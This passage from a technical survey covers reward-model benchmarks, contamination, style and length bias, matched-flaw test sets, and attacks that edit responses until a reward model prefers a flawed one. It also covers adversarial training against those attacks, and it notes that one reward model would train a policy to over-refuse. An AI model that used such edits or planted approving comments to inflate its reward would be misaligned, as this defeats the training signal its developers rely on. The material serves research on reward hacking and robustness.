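RMB covers 49 everyday scenarios, 37 for helpfulness and 12 for harmlessness, with over 18,000 preference pairs. Most of its prompts come from the public part of WildChat, and 14 models wrote the responses. For each prompt, GPT-4 Turbo first listed five features that a good answer should have, then rated every response on a five-point scale. Zhou and colleagues paired responses with different ratings, but left out pairs whose ratings were very far apart because they would have been too easy.

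This lets RMB cover ordinary requests for advice or creative writing, where there is no bug or false statement to point to. It also means RMB measures agreement with GPT-4. Zhou and colleagues had three people judge 200 pairs, and these annotators agreed with GPT-4's labels on 75.4% of helpfulness pairs and 78.0% of harmlessness pairs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched 83.8% of the helpfulness labels, more than the human annotators. At that level, a higher score may mean only that a model's preferences are closer to GPT-4's.

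In the same check on RewardBench, human agreement with the labels was 74.8% for helpfulness and 89.1% for harmlessness. High accuracy on either benchmark is therefore not the same as high agreement with typical readers. A quarter of the RewardBench helpfulness labels are not necessarily wrong, though, since people reading quickly can miss a real error.

RewardBench 2 relies less on a single model's labels. For Factuality, GPT-4o first sorted the responses into accurate and inaccurate ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then picked the most accurate of the four, and Malik and colleagues discarded the roughly 30% of items on which the two models disagreed. This probably removed many bad labels, along with some hard questions on which only one model was right. This filter cannot remove errors that both models make, and judges from different families often mark the same wrong answers as correct, as Zhou's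 experiment with grade-school mathematics showed.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores only 73.3% in the Factuality domain, even though it had picked the labelled response as the most accurate on every item that was kept. This is probably because the prompts differed. The builders had asked which response was most accurate, whereas judges taking the benchmark are asked to pick the best response or rate each one. If that explains the gap, the wording of the question can make a judge miss about a quarter of the items, and a generative reward model's score means little without the prompt that produced it.

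Checking items by hand does not resolve disagreements about policy either. In one Safety item, a user asks how to build a homemade tattoo gun, and the response marked correct is a refusal. Malik and colleagues left out several categories where they expected disagreement, but a developer might still want this question answered, with warnings about infection. That developer's reward model would be marked wrong on this item for preferring the answer the developer wants.

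### Contamination

Contamination is the use of evaluation data in training, intentional or not. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) traces most of it to training data scraped from the web, and lists several well-known training sets that contain prompts from popular evaluations. Pan and colleagues count it among the main weaknesses of current reasoning benchmarks. A contaminated reward model may have learned the preferred answers to particular prompts without getting better at judging answers to new prompts.

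The Skywork preference data is the best-documented case of reward-model training data overlapping with a test set. The first release had about 80,000 pairs, and its developers later found that 5,402 of its prompts overlapped with RewardBench. The overlap came from Magpie Ultra, a set of synthetic prompts. After the developers removed the affected pairs and retrained the 8-billion-parameter model with the same settings, its RewardBench score rose from 92.5 to 93.1.

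The model's high score evidently did not depend on the removed pairs. The result is weaker evidence that contamination is harmless in general, because the cleaned data still shared long word sequences with 460 RewardBench prompts, down from 673 before cleaning. A dataset cleaned for one benchmark may also still overlap with others. *BiasReducer* (2026) later checked the cleaned release against its own evaluation benchmarks and removed examples with matching prompts or shared runs of 13 words, which cut the data from 77,004 examples to 66,850.

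Overlap checks of this kind can also miss paraphrases. Lambert describes models trained on mathematics problems with the same wording as the test but different numbers, and a check for exact prompts might not catch a more thorough rewrite. *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) warns that benchmarks built from AI-generated data, including RewardBench and RM-Bench (a test of sensitivity to style), are also at risk. The paper's own benchmark uses validation sets, because developers usually leave those out of training.

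*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) uses only benchmarks released no earlier than a month before the base model, so the base model is unlikely to have seen them. This rule does not cover the preference data that developers later use to turn the base model into a reward model. RewardBench 2 was built with unpublished prompts, but anyone has been able to download them since 2025, so it is less safe to assume that newer reward models have not seen them.

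A leaderboard can also become less informative without any leaked data. Developers try several datasets and settings and keep whichever scores best, which gradually fits their models to the benchmark. This is selection on a proxy, as in best-of-n sampling, but applied to models instead of responses. Malik and colleagues found that scores on RewardBench and RewardBench 2 correlated more strongly for reward models they had trained themselves than for models from other developers. They suggest that the other developers' models may have been tuned to the first benchmark.

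A tester who did not train the model can seldom rule out contamination. The most useful information to request is where the preference data came from and how the developer checked it for overlap with the test set. A few hundred private items in the same format would help more. A model that does much worse on those than on the public set has probably learned something specific to the public set, unless the private items are harder. Testing a few reward models of known quality on both sets can show whether they are.

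### What to read besides the average

Two reward models with almost the same average score can have very different strengths. Malik and colleagues trained one 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the Tulu preference data and another on the Skywork data, and their averages were 69.4 and 70.5. The Tulu model scored 75.4 on Factuality and 76.2 on Focus, while the Skywork model scored 62.5 and 92.3. The Tulu model looks like the better choice for training a policy to answer factual questions, despite its lower average. In VentureBeat's *Your AI models are failing in production*, Lambert likewise advised users to choose by the dimensions that matter most to them.

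Two models can have similar averages in one category but opposite faults. In RewardBench's Safety category, Tulu 2 70B averages 83.9 and StableLM 2 12B averages 82.6. On harmless prompts that contain alarming words, Tulu correctly prefers the helpful answer 90.4% of the time and StableLM only 56.8%. StableLM does better on dangerous requests, scoring 93.0% to Tulu's 82.0%. A policy trained against StableLM would probably refuse too often, which its Safety average doesn't show.

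Results in small domains deserve some caution because the final score weights all six domains equally. One item in precise instruction following moves the average about three times as much as one item in Focus. The best Skywork model leads Gemini 2.5 Pro in precise instruction following by 66.3 to 61.9, a difference of seven prompts. If Ties is treated as ordinary accuracy, the sampling error of the Skywork model's average is about 1.1 points, and roughly nine-tenths of the variance comes from Ties, Math and precise instruction following. So a gap of about a point between two models is weak evidence that one is better.

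Generative judges also get a small advantage in the published results, because Malik and colleagues tested each one in two ways and reported the higher score. In one test, the judge picked the best of four responses, and in the other, it rated each response from 1 to 10. Judges often gave several responses the same rating, and a correct response that tied for first with one other earned half a point. Anyone who plans to use ratings in training needs the score from the ratings test.

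These figures don't show how a reward model behaves once a policy starts optimising against it, and Malik and colleagues found that the average tracks best-of-n results much better than results after PPO. RewardBench 2 is still a quick first filter. It takes about eight minutes to run on a model with 8 billion parameters and half an hour on one with 70 billion, so a tester can rerun it instead of relying on a published average. A tester who keeps the score of every response, not just the wins, can also see whether the model preferred a wrong answer narrowly or scored it far above the right one.

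## Test sets that change style, wording or one flaw

The two responses in an ordinary preference pair usually differ in length, tone, formatting and content at once, so a wrong ranking seldom shows why the reward model went wrong. Some benchmarks therefore hold most of a response fixed and vary one thing. If the ranking then flips, that change is the likely cause.

### RM-Bench: subtle errors in three styles

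*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with three descriptions of Schrödinger's cat. The first correctly says the cat illustrates quantum superposition, and a reward model with 8 billion parameters scored it 4.48. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" made the description false but lowered the score by only 0.01, to 4.47. Adding a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the false version raised its score by 0.19, to 4.66.

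Each item in their benchmark starts with a correct and an incorrect response to the same prompt, and GPT-4o wrote nearly all of these responses. For chat questions, the researchers got GPT-4o to insert a factual error into a good answer, and human annotators confirmed the error. For mathematics and code, they sampled many solutions and kept one correct and one incorrect. For safety, they paired a helpful answer with a needless refusal when the request was harmless, and a refusal with a harmful answer from an uncensored Llama model when it was dangerous.

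GPT-4o's usual answers are detailed and formatted in Markdown, with headings and bullet points. The researchers had it strip out the formatting to make a plain detailed version, then summarise that to make a short one. In the chat domain, the correct responses average 423, 351 and 40 tokens in the three styles. Comparing each correct version with each incorrect one gives nine comparisons per prompt, which fall into three settings:

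- Easy: the correct response has the more elaborate style.
- Normal: both responses have the same style.
- Hard: the correct response has the plainer style.

With about 1,330 prompts, the figure given in *AdaJudge* (2026), that makes roughly 12,000 comparisons.

The hard setting puts the better content in the plainer style, so a model that has learned to prefer length or formatting will tend to choose the wrong answer. A model that scored only style would get 100% on easy, about 50% on normal and 0% on hard. Its average would be 50%, the same as random guessing, so the average alone would not reveal its reliance on style. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) also treats a high easy score with a low hard one as a sign that a model relies on length or formatting.

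Hard accuracy depends on how much style adds to a score compared with correctness. Suppose correct content adds 1.0 and each step up in style adds 0.8. A plain correct answer beats an incorrect one by 0.2 if the incorrect answer is one step more elaborate, but loses by 0.6 if it is two steps more elaborate. The model would score 100% on easy and normal, and two-thirds on hard.

These are some of the 2024 results:

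| Model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 | 70.1 |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0 | 71.4 | 56.1 | 69.5 |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5 | 67.6 | 69.4 | 64.8 |
| Tulu 2.5 13B, trained on Chatbot Arena votes | 87.0 | 54.2 | 15.5 | 52.2 |

The top two averages are almost equal, but the Skywork model relies much more on style. It scored only 28.4% on hard mathematics and 30.7% on hard code, so it usually preferred the wrong solution when that was the more elaborate one. SOLAR, by contrast, does worse when the correct answer is more elaborate. The Tulu model comes close to the pure style scorer described above.

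Low scores on hard chat items are more open to dispute. These items can pair a correct 40-token summary with a detailed answer of more than 400 tokens that contains a factual error, and some readers would still find the longer answer more useful. The Markdown chat responses are also imperfectly matched for length. The incorrect ones average 489 tokens, 66 more than the correct ones, so even the normal setting slightly penalises a preference for length.

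### Length bias in both directions

Developers have known about length bias for years, and some have overcorrected for it. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) measured length bias in *One Bias After Another* using grade-school mathematics problems. For each problem, they took a correct and an incorrect answer from Llama 3.1 8B, averaging 171 and 184 words respectively, and had the same model expand the correct answer to an average of 477 words. A reward model that ignores length should prefer the correct answer equally often whether it is the original or the expanded version.

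An older reward model built on DeBERTa, a small language model, did no better than chance at choosing short correct answers over incorrect ones, but it usually preferred long correct answers to the incorrect ones. Several newer models did worse with the long versions, sometimes ranking a short wrong answer above a long correct one. Fein and colleagues link this to training data that developers had curated to remove the preference for length. Llama may also have added mistakes while padding its answers, which would justify part of the penalty.

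A reward model that has overcorrected for a bias toward elaborate style can score very well on RM-Bench's hard setting, where the better response is always the plainer one, so a tester also needs its score on the easy setting.

Length also carries some real information about quality. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites experiments with two corrections, balancing the lengths in the training data and giving the model separate outputs for length and quality. Both weakened the link between length and reward, but lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators preferred the longer answer.

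Other features are harder to isolate than length, because a language model that rewrites a response may change more than the tester wanted. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) makes pairs that differ in jargon or vagueness by having a model rewrite a response to change that feature, then rewrite the result to change it back. The model has written both versions in the pair, so any phrasing it tends to add is less likely to explain a difference in score. For vagueness, the paper also instructs the model to keep the two versions about the same length.

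### reWordBench: the same content in other words

RM-Bench varies the difference in style between the two responses. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) usually makes the same change to both, so their ranking should stay the same even if both get worse. It applies 28 changes to RewardBench items. Some wrap the text in a template, such as ten quotation marks on each side. Others imitate typing errors, machine translation or speech recognition, and the rest target code, mathematics or safety.

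The tests covered ten leading models from the December 2024 RewardBench leaderboard, seven scalar and three generative. The table shows accuracy before and after some of the changes for one scalar and one generative model.

| Change | Skywork-Reward 8B (scalar) | Skywork-Critic 70B (generative) |
|---|---|---|
| One word deleted from the prompt and each response | 91 → 89 | 92 → 90 |
| Prompt and responses paraphrased | 91 → 75 | 92 → 82 |
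| Letters replaced by look-alikes from other alphabets | 90 → 59 | 92 → 59 |
| Answer formats swapped (mathematics) | 95 → 73 | 97 → 83 |
| "# bad" added to every line of both programs | 93 → 93 | 99 → 99 |
| "# bad" added to the correct program, "# good" to the faulty one | 93 → 22 | 99 → 42 |
| Each program followed by the other one, which never runs | 93 → 15 | 99 → 49 |

The mathematics result exposes a flaw in RewardBench. The final answer is always in a box in the correct solutions and always under an "Answer" heading in the incorrect ones. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, the scalar Skywork model's score fell by 22 points, so part of its original score had come from recognising the box. InternLM2-20B went from 94% to 95%, so the flaw does not inflate every model's score.

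The failures on look-alike letters matter less, because a developer can convert the letters to ordinary ones before scoring. The code comments are more worrying, since a policy could easily learn to write approving remarks beside its own code. The drop for paraphrases is harder to interpret, because Llama 3 70B wrote them and the researchers checked only a small number by hand. Some of the lost accuracy may come from paraphrases that changed which response was better.

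Some changes raised accuracy. Adding the "# bad" comments to both programs raised the accuracy of one scalar model, QRM-Llama3.1-8B, from 70% to 91% on Python items. A useless comment should not change how a model ranks the two programs, so this gain is not a sign of robustness. The scalar model with the highest original accuracy lost its lead under 18 of the 28 changes.

### Training that ties the scores of paraphrases together

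To make a reward model less sensitive to wording, Wu and colleagues trained one on responses that already had quality scores, and added a paraphrase of each response. If s is the known score of response y, and y′ is its paraphrase, the loss is

(r(x, y) − s)² + α(r(x, y) − r(x, y′))².

The first term is the ordinary training loss on the known scores. The second penalises any difference between the scores the model gives the two wordings, and the researchers set α to 10. They compared this with simpler data augmentation, which treats the paraphrase as another response with score s. Neither method requires attacking the model, unlike training on edits that an attacker has found.

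| RewardBench category | Standard: original / changed | Augmented: original / changed | Tied scores: original / changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6 / 78.3 | 93.0 / 80.8 | 90.5 / 82.6 |
| Chat Hard | 70.6 / 54.1 | 67.5 / 54.6 | 66.4 / 57.7 |
| Safety | 84.6 / 75.3 | 79.8 / 72.6 | 78.9 / 73.1 |
| Reasoning | 86.6 / 65.9 | 85.2 / 67.0 | 84.9 / 69.1 |

Training only on paraphrases also reduced the drop in accuracy on other kinds of changes. In Chat Hard, tying the scores cut the drop from about 16.5 points to 8.7. More than half of that reduction came from lower accuracy on the original items, which fell by 4.2 points, while accuracy on the changed items rose by 3.6. In Safety, the drop also shrank, but the new model was less accurate on both the original and the changed items. A drop in accuracy should be reported with the two accuracies behind it, because a reward model that ranked at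 random would have no drop.

The researchers also used the new model to choose the best of 64 responses. A Llama 3 70B judge preferred its choices to those of the standard model in up to 59% of comparisons. To check that the judge was not just rewarding length, they compared only responses whose lengths differed by at most three tokens. The new model's choices still won 58% and 57% of the time on two sets of prompts. When they fine-tuned a policy on the chosen responses instead, the win rate in this check was 52%, which is indistinguishable from a tie with only 100 to 250 comparisons in each check. The judge was also the model that had written the training paraphrases, and no people compared the outputs.

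### RewardHackBench: thirteen kinds of flaw

*HARVE*, by a different group (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026), extended the matched-pair approach to professional advice. Its benchmark, RewardHackBench, has 1,203 pairs of one good and one flawed response, including 784 new pairs on law, policy and compliance. Two attorneys admitted to the New York bar wrote or revised the questions and good answers, starting from examples written by language models and material from existing legal benchmarks. GPT-5-mini then rewrote each good answer to add one kind of flaw while keeping its length and structure. Three American law students, supervised by the attorneys, accepted, revised or rejected each pair. The flawed answers average 1.01 times the length of the good ones.

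The other 419 pairs come from LLMBar, through RewardBench's Chat Hard category. The table shows the lowest and highest scores among eight scalar reward models, with 0.6 to 20 billion parameters, on the 967 test pairs. The last five rows show scores on these 419 reused pairs.

| Kind of flaw | Lowest accuracy | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Invented court cases | 33.9 | 98.4 |
| Heavier legal jargon | 60.9 | 87.0 |
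| Extra citations that don't support the point | 46.3 | 95.5 |
| One part of a legal test missing | 45.7 | 78.6 |
| Burden of proof assigned to the wrong party | 87.1 | 100.0 |
| Reasoning bent towards what the user wants | 51.4 | 98.6 |
| Legal disclaimers in place of an answer | 64.3 | 98.6 |
| Words such as "likely" and "generally" removed | 21.4 | 77.1 |
| Answer to a similar but different prompt | 44.8 | 90.3 |
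| Answer to an altered instruction | 43.5 | 95.7 |
| Confident factual errors | 61.7 | 80.9 |
| Naturally occurring errors in polished answers | 88.0 | 95.0 |
| Distractors designed by hand | 43.5 | 87.0 |

Overall accuracy ranged from 67.5% to 84.1%, but accuracy on some individual flaws was much lower. GRM-Llama-3.2-3B had the lowest score, preferring the overconfident answer in nearly four out of five pairs where the only planned change was to remove the hedges. Most of the other scores just below 50% are weaker evidence of a problem, because each legal flaw has only 62 to 70 test pairs, which gives a score near 50% a standard error of about 6 points.

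The reused items also affect the ranking. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B leads overall with 84.1%, but on the 548 legal test pairs alone it scores 80.5% and comes fourth. InternLM2-20B is first on those pairs with 82.7%, just ahead of a newer Skywork model with 3 billion parameters. The differences among these models are small enough to be due to chance, but the overall leader ranks first only because of items that had been public for years.

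Answers matched for length can still differ in more than one way. In the paper's published example, a tenant asks what defences they have against eviction and which procedural steps to take. The flawed answer cites an invented case, as intended, but also leaves out most of the procedural steps that the good answer gives. A reward model could therefore rank this pair correctly without detecting the false citation. The jargon pairs raise a different doubt, because their flawed answers reach the same legal conclusion in heavier prose, so preferring them is a poor choice of style rather than a legal error.

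### HARVE: editing the scoring vector

Liu and colleagues also proposed a repair that requires no retraining. A scalar reward model turns the prompt and response into a long list of numbers, the hidden state h, and its last layer multiplies this by a fixed vector w:

r(x, y) = w · h(x, y).

If flawed answers shift h in a consistent direction, and w rewards that direction, changing w can remove the reward. HARVE does this in four steps:

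1. Find the three or four legal flaws on which the model does worst, using about 20 training pairs for each.
2. For each flaw k, keep only the pairs in which the model preferred the flawed answer. Average the difference h(flawed) − h(good) over these pairs and rescale it to length 1, which gives a direction v_k.
3. Build the matrix P that projects any vector onto the space spanned by these directions.
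4. Replace the scoring vector with w_new = w − αPw.

The edit multiplies the original reward for movement in any of the chosen directions by 1 − α, so α = 1 removes that reward and a larger α turns it into a penalty. The researchers chose a separate α for each of the eight models, from 1.10 to 2.50, so every edited model penalises movement that the original rewarded. For RM-Mistral-7B, with α = 2.5, the penalty is one and a half times as strong as the original reward.

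Editing raised average accuracy on the targeted flaws from 62.3% to 86.2%. Fine-tuning on the same legal pairs, mixed with five times as many general ones, reached 69.6%. But this fine-tuning was light, used fewer than 1,000 pairs and hardly changed some of the models, so the comparison doesn't show that editing would beat more thorough retraining.

The edits also lowered some scores. Three of the eight models got worse on the untargeted flaws, by 0.4, 1.6 and 1.9 points. On RM-Bench's hard setting, GRM-Llama-3.2-3B improved from 31.8% to 64.3% on chat but fell from 36.2% to 28.9% on mathematics. The smallest Skywork model lost 7 points on code. These figures and the averages above come from the paper's main results table, which does not fully match its text. In the text, the average gain on targeted flaws is 21.1 points instead of 24.0, and all eight models improve on the untargeted flaws.

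The average gain on the hard setting was 5.3 points, or 3.1 without RM-Mistral-7B, which rose from 44.4% to 65.1%. Liu and colleagues chose α partly by its effect on RM-Bench, so these gains are not a clean test on unseen data. They also report only the hard setting, where a model that has learned to penalize elaborate answers scores as well as one that ignores style. RM-Mistral-7B had the largest gain and the strongest reversal, so its score on the easy setting would be especially useful.

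Their RM-Bench averages also can't be compared with the original ones. The original paper weights its four domains equally, while they weight every item equally, so the relatively easy safety domain makes up a third of their score. This is mostly why RM-Mistral-7B's hard accuracy is 34.9% in the original paper and 44.4% in theirs before any edit.

Fein and colleagues had used a closely related repair on length bias. They removed a direction from the hidden state instead of from w, but with a linear last layer this gives the same score as HARVE with α = 1. They took the direction from the difference between long and short correct answers. Removing it reduced the correlation between length and reward in the DeBERTa model from 0.61 to 0.07, while average accuracy on RewardBench 2 across five models fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. When the models chose among 64 solutions to each mathematics problem,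 the share of correct choices rose from 62.1% to 62.8%.

The method failed on sycophancy. When a user suggested a wrong answer, the five models favoured agreement on 24% to 63% of questions that they otherwise got right. Removing a direction for agreement could not reduce this without side effects, such as less agreement with users who were right. In Liu and colleagues' legal pairs, removing the full direction for each targeted flaw raised accuracy on those flaws by an average of 16.7 points. Removing only a general style direction changed accuracy by −0.8 points, and removing only what remained of each flaw's direction without general style added 5.3. These flaws evidently involve more than general polish, so a developer could not fix them all with a single correction for style.

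### Planted flaws and optimisation

All three benchmarks use flaws that their builders planted or selected. None of the flaws came from a policy optimising against the reward models under test. Wu and colleagues say they designed their changes by hand, without reference to any particular model, and expect learned attacks to reduce accuracy further. These test sets contain nothing like the high-scoring nonsense from Zhang and colleagues' trained attacker, so a reward model could rank every matched pair correctly and still give such text a high score. The number of pairs for each flaw also depends on how many the builders made or borrowed, and does not indicate how soon a policy would find that flaw.

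Liu and colleagues did not test their edited models in best-of-n sampling or policy training, but *BiasReducer*, a later paper with some of the same authors, did. Its method learns separate edits for features such as length, formatting and confidence, then applies those that most affect the scores on a new dataset. It doesn't require labels showing which responses are better. Across five reward models, average accuracy on RM-Bench's hard setting rose from 52.5% to 60.8%.

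The researchers then trained two small policies with GRPO, once against the original RM-Mistral-7B and once against the edited version. Claude Sonnet 5 rated the quality of the results from 1 to 10.

| Policy | Training reward | Quality | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None (before training) | 4.24 | 274 |
| Qwen3-4B | Original | 4.29 | 331 |
| Qwen3-4B | Edited | 4.53 | 285 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | None (before training) | 3.85 | 301 |
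| Llama-3.2-3B | Original | 4.02 | 318 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Edited | 4.01 | 291 |

The edit prevented most of the growth in answer length for Qwen and all of it for Llama, and the judge rated both policies less sycophantic. Answer quality improved for Qwen but stayed about the same for Llama, even though the edit had raised its reward model's accuracy on RM-Bench's hard setting by nearly 11 points.

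## Editing text to raise its score, and training against the edits

A tester can edit a rejected response step by step, keeping the changes that raise its score most, until the target reward model prefers it to the chosen response. This requires only a way to propose edits and enough computing power to score them, with no trained attacker or flaws planted in advance. *The Trickle-down Impact of Reward (In-)consistency on RLHF* (2023) had already tested a reward model with character-level and word-level attacks. Tamber and colleagues added other kinds of edits and then trained reward models to resist them.

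### Four kinds of edit

The simplest attacks edit characters or words. The attacker doesn't try to guess which edits will raise the score, so the attack depends on trying many edits.

HotFlip makes better guesses by using the target's gradients. Let x(t, u) be 1 if the token at position t is u, and 0 otherwise. If the token there now is v, the estimated change in the score r from replacing it with u is

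∂r/∂x(t, u) − ∂r/∂x(t, v).

A 300-token response has about 38 million possible single-token swaps when the vocabulary has 128,000 tokens, too many to score one by one. A single gradient computation estimates how each swap would change the score. *HotFlip* (2017) introduced this method to fool a classifier that read text character by character. The estimate assumes that the score changes linearly from one token to the next, which is only roughly true, so the attacker computes the actual scores of the most promising swaps before keeping any.

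The third attack uses a masked language model, which is trained to fill gaps in text. The attacker hides a word, uses this model to generate replacements, and scores them. The attack needs no access to the target's weights, and its results are usually much more readable than those of the first two attacks.

The last attack inserts an unrelated sentence from Wikipedia or a web page into the chosen response. Tamber and colleagues put it at the start, middle or end, or had a language model blend it in. They made 100 versions of each response with each method and counted how often the score rose.

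One example starts from a request for a guide to building a racial slur generator. The reward model correctly scores a refusal above a response that provides the guide. Editing only the later steps of the guide reversed this ranking after 4,295 character and word edits, 371 HotFlip swaps or 195 masked-model swaps. The character edits left gibberish. The masked-model version was still partly readable, but it now included a remark that generating racist content is illegal and an instruction to make the generator almost useless. Raising the score for such changes is not clearly a mistake, so high success rates for masked-model swaps overstate real errors by an unknown amount.

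### Beam search and the search budget

An attacker who kept only the best edit at each stage could easily get stuck, because some edits help only in combination. Beam search keeps several versions going at once. In Tamber and colleagues' tests, each round works as follows:

1. Make 16 variants of each of the 16 current versions, giving 256 candidates.
2. Score all the candidates with the target reward model.
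3. Keep the 16 best, of which up to 8 may be versions from the round before.
4. Stop if one of them outscores the chosen response, or if this was round 512.

The limit on rounds has a large effect on the result. Suppose a rejected response starts 3 points behind and gains 0.03 points per round against an ordinary reward model, so it catches up after 100 rounds. If adversarial training halves the gain, catching up takes 200 rounds. A tester who stops at 128 rounds will see the attack succeed only on the first model and may conclude that the training solved the problem, even though the attack would succeed on both models within 512 rounds.

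Tamber and colleagues measured this effect on retrievers, which score how relevant a passage is to a search query. They used character and word edits and ran the smaller search with 8 versions, 8 variants of each and 128 rounds, a sixteenth of the full budget.

| Retriever | Success, small budget | Success, full budget |
|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 72.2% | 99.7% |
| Trained strongly against these edits | 9.3% | 78.0% |

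The small search makes the trained retriever look nearly safe. The comparison did not include reward models, but the search is not specific to retrievers. Howe, Mckenzie and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, found a similar pattern in text classifiers. Even after adversarial training, attack success rose smoothly with the attacker's computing power.

The synonym attack TextFooler may also have performed poorly partly because Bukharin and colleagues allowed it only 50 attempts per prompt. A large search is practical for small reward models. In Tamber and colleagues' test, running the HotFlip attack on all 300 rejected responses took about 24 hours on one H100 processor, or roughly five minutes per response.

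### Training against the edits

The simplest defence adds a penalty to the usual preference loss. During training, the researchers make one edit to each response y, giving y′, and add

w × max(0, r(y′) − r(y))².

This squared hinge penalty has a weight w, which sets the strength of the training. If the original scores 2.0 and the edited version 2.3, the penalty is 0.09w. If the edited version scores 1.5, there is no penalty, because a damaged response ought to score lower. The paraphrase training tested on reWordBench penalises differences in both directions, which makes sense only if the two texts are equally good. Tamber and colleagues used the squared hinge penalty to train separate models on character and word edits, HotFlip swaps and inserted sentences.

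Projected gradient descent (PGD) works on the network's internal representation of the text instead. A language model first converts each token into a list of numbers, its embedding. PGD adds a small random shift δ to the embeddings, then moves it one step in the direction that increases the preference loss most. If the shift has grown longer than a limit ε, PGD shortens it to fit. Training then minimises

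loss(original embeddings) + loss(embeddings + δ).

Projected gradient descent (PGD) usually shifts embeddings to points that match no real token, so it trains the model on inputs that nobody could type. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) uses embeddings to attack process reward models, which judge the steps of a solution. It optimises extra vectors to raise the scores these models give to flawed mathematics. A second version of the attack forces the vectors to correspond to real tokens.

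The combined method applies PGD to every example and adds one of the three hinge penalties, chosen at random for each response. Tamber and colleagues also tried training the model to give paraphrases similar scores, but left this out of the combined method because it gave little protection.

### Results on 100 prompts

The reward models had 3 billion parameters, and the test used 100 prompts from RewardBench 2. Tamber and colleagues first removed every prompt on which any model in the comparison already preferred a rejected response, so any reversal came from the attack. Each prompt has three rejected responses, giving 300 attacks of each editing type per model. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded, with the average number of rounds in brackets. The last column averages accuracy on RewardBench 2 and on a set of human preferences called PPE.

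| Training | Character and word edits | HotFlip swaps | Masked-model swaps | Inserted sentences | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.3% (98) | 95.3% (94) | 99.3% (49) | 2.33% | 63.3 |
| Character and word edits | 67.0% (256) | 88.0% (176) | 96.0% (71) | 1.79% | 63.0 |
| HotFlip swaps | 73.7% (226) | 68.3% (258) | 97.0% (76) | 2.04% | 63.2 |
| PGD | 89.0% (148) | 92.7% (123) | 98.0% (66) | 1.99% | 63.3 |
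| Inserted sentences | 85.0% (163) | 92.0% (142) | 97.7% (74) | 0.03% | 63.4 |
| Paraphrases | 92.7% (128) | 94.0% (118) | 98.7% (61) | 2.23% | 62.7 |
| Combined | 62.7% (276) | 64.7% (272) | 97.0% (83) | 0.03% | 62.9 |

The averages count each failed attack as 512 rounds, so they reflect both how often attacks fail and how many rounds successful ones take. After combined training, attacks with character and word edits failed more often, and the successful ones took about 135 rounds on average, up from about 68. Masked-model swaps still worked on 291 of 300 responses, compared with 298 before, though successful attacks took about 70 rounds instead of 45.

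HotFlip training gave useful protection against character and word edits as well as against HotFlip itself. Training on character and word edits transferred less well to HotFlip, cutting its success rate by only 7 points. PGD training gave weaker protection against every kind of edit. At its weakest and strongest settings, it also raised the success rate of inserted sentences from 2.3% to about 4%.

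Training on inserted sentences nearly eliminated the insertion attack, and protected the reward model better than PGD did against the other three attacks. This benefit doesn't seem to be general, because in rerankers, which reorder search results by relevance, the same training made all three editing attacks slightly more successful. A developer who has trained against one attack still has to test the others.

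The table compares models trained at medium strength. Strong HotFlip training alone cut attack success to 30.3% for character and word edits, 42.0% for HotFlip and 89.7% for masked-model swaps, all well below the combined model's rates. Accuracy was 62.8, almost the same as the combined model's. The combined model did better only against inserted sentences, which succeeded 0.03% of the time, compared with 1.04% for strong HotFlip training. Tamber and colleagues also built a stronger combined model, but published only its accuracy and its results in policy training, so it is unclear whether mixing methods beats training harder on HotFlip.

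Ordinary preference training can affect robustness as much as adversarial training. The Skywork-Reward-V2 models were trained on 26 million preference pairs and, as far as Tamber and colleagues know, had no adversarial training. The 3-billion-parameter version has the same base model as the reward models in the table, but character and word edits succeeded on it only 57.3% of the time, and masked-model swaps succeeded 89.7% of the time. The same attacks succeeded more often on the 8-billion-parameter version, which leads the revised RewardBench 2 table, at 84.0% and 93.7%. Neither greater size nor higher benchmark accuracy reliably made these models harder to attack.

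### Effect on policy training

Most of these attacks produce scrambled text that a policy is unlikely to write, so resistance to them is useful mainly if it also helps in training. Tamber and colleagues trained policies with 3 and 8 billion parameters against ordinary and combined reward models, using two settings of the KL penalty. Policies trained against the combined models tended to stay closer to their starting point, with KL divergence per token highest for the ordinary reward model, lower for the medium-strength combined model and lowest for the strong one.

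Gemini 3 Flash then compared the 8-billion-parameter policies' answers to 1,774 prompts, rating each pair in both orders on a scale from −2 to 2.

| Reward model behind the first policy | KL penalty | Won / tied / lost against the ordinary reward model's policy | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined, medium | 0.01 | 46.3% / 11.1% / 42.6% | +0.07 |
| Combined, medium | 0.02 | 46.1% / 14.0% / 39.9% | +0.10 |
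| Combined, strong | 0.01 | 46.5% / 11.0% / 42.5% | +0.07 |
| Combined, strong | 0.02 | 45.8% / 15.3% / 38.9% | +0.10 |

All four differences are statistically significant but small. Leaving out ties, the policies trained against combined models won 52% to 54% of comparisons. The ordinary reward model also worked reasonably well, since the policies trained against it beat the untrained starting model by 0.21 to 0.29 points. These runs therefore test how much adversarial training improves a run that was already working, and provide little evidence about whether it would prevent a collapse.

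The medium-strength reward model was also slightly more accurate than the ordinary one (71.4% against 70.3% on RewardBench 2), which could explain some of its advantage. Accuracy is a weaker explanation for the strong version's results. That version produced equally good policies, although it only matched the ordinary model on RewardBench 2 and had a slightly higher loss on held-out preferences.

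Tamber and colleagues interpret the lower KL divergence and better ratings as a reduction in reward hacking. A lower KL divergence alone could mean that the policy had learned less, so the argument depends on the ratings, which came from a language model, Gemini. They did not check the answers with human judges or track a gold reward during training. If Gemini shares some of the reward models' weaknesses, it would have missed reward hacking that exploits those weaknesses.

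### Trivial strings that fool judge models

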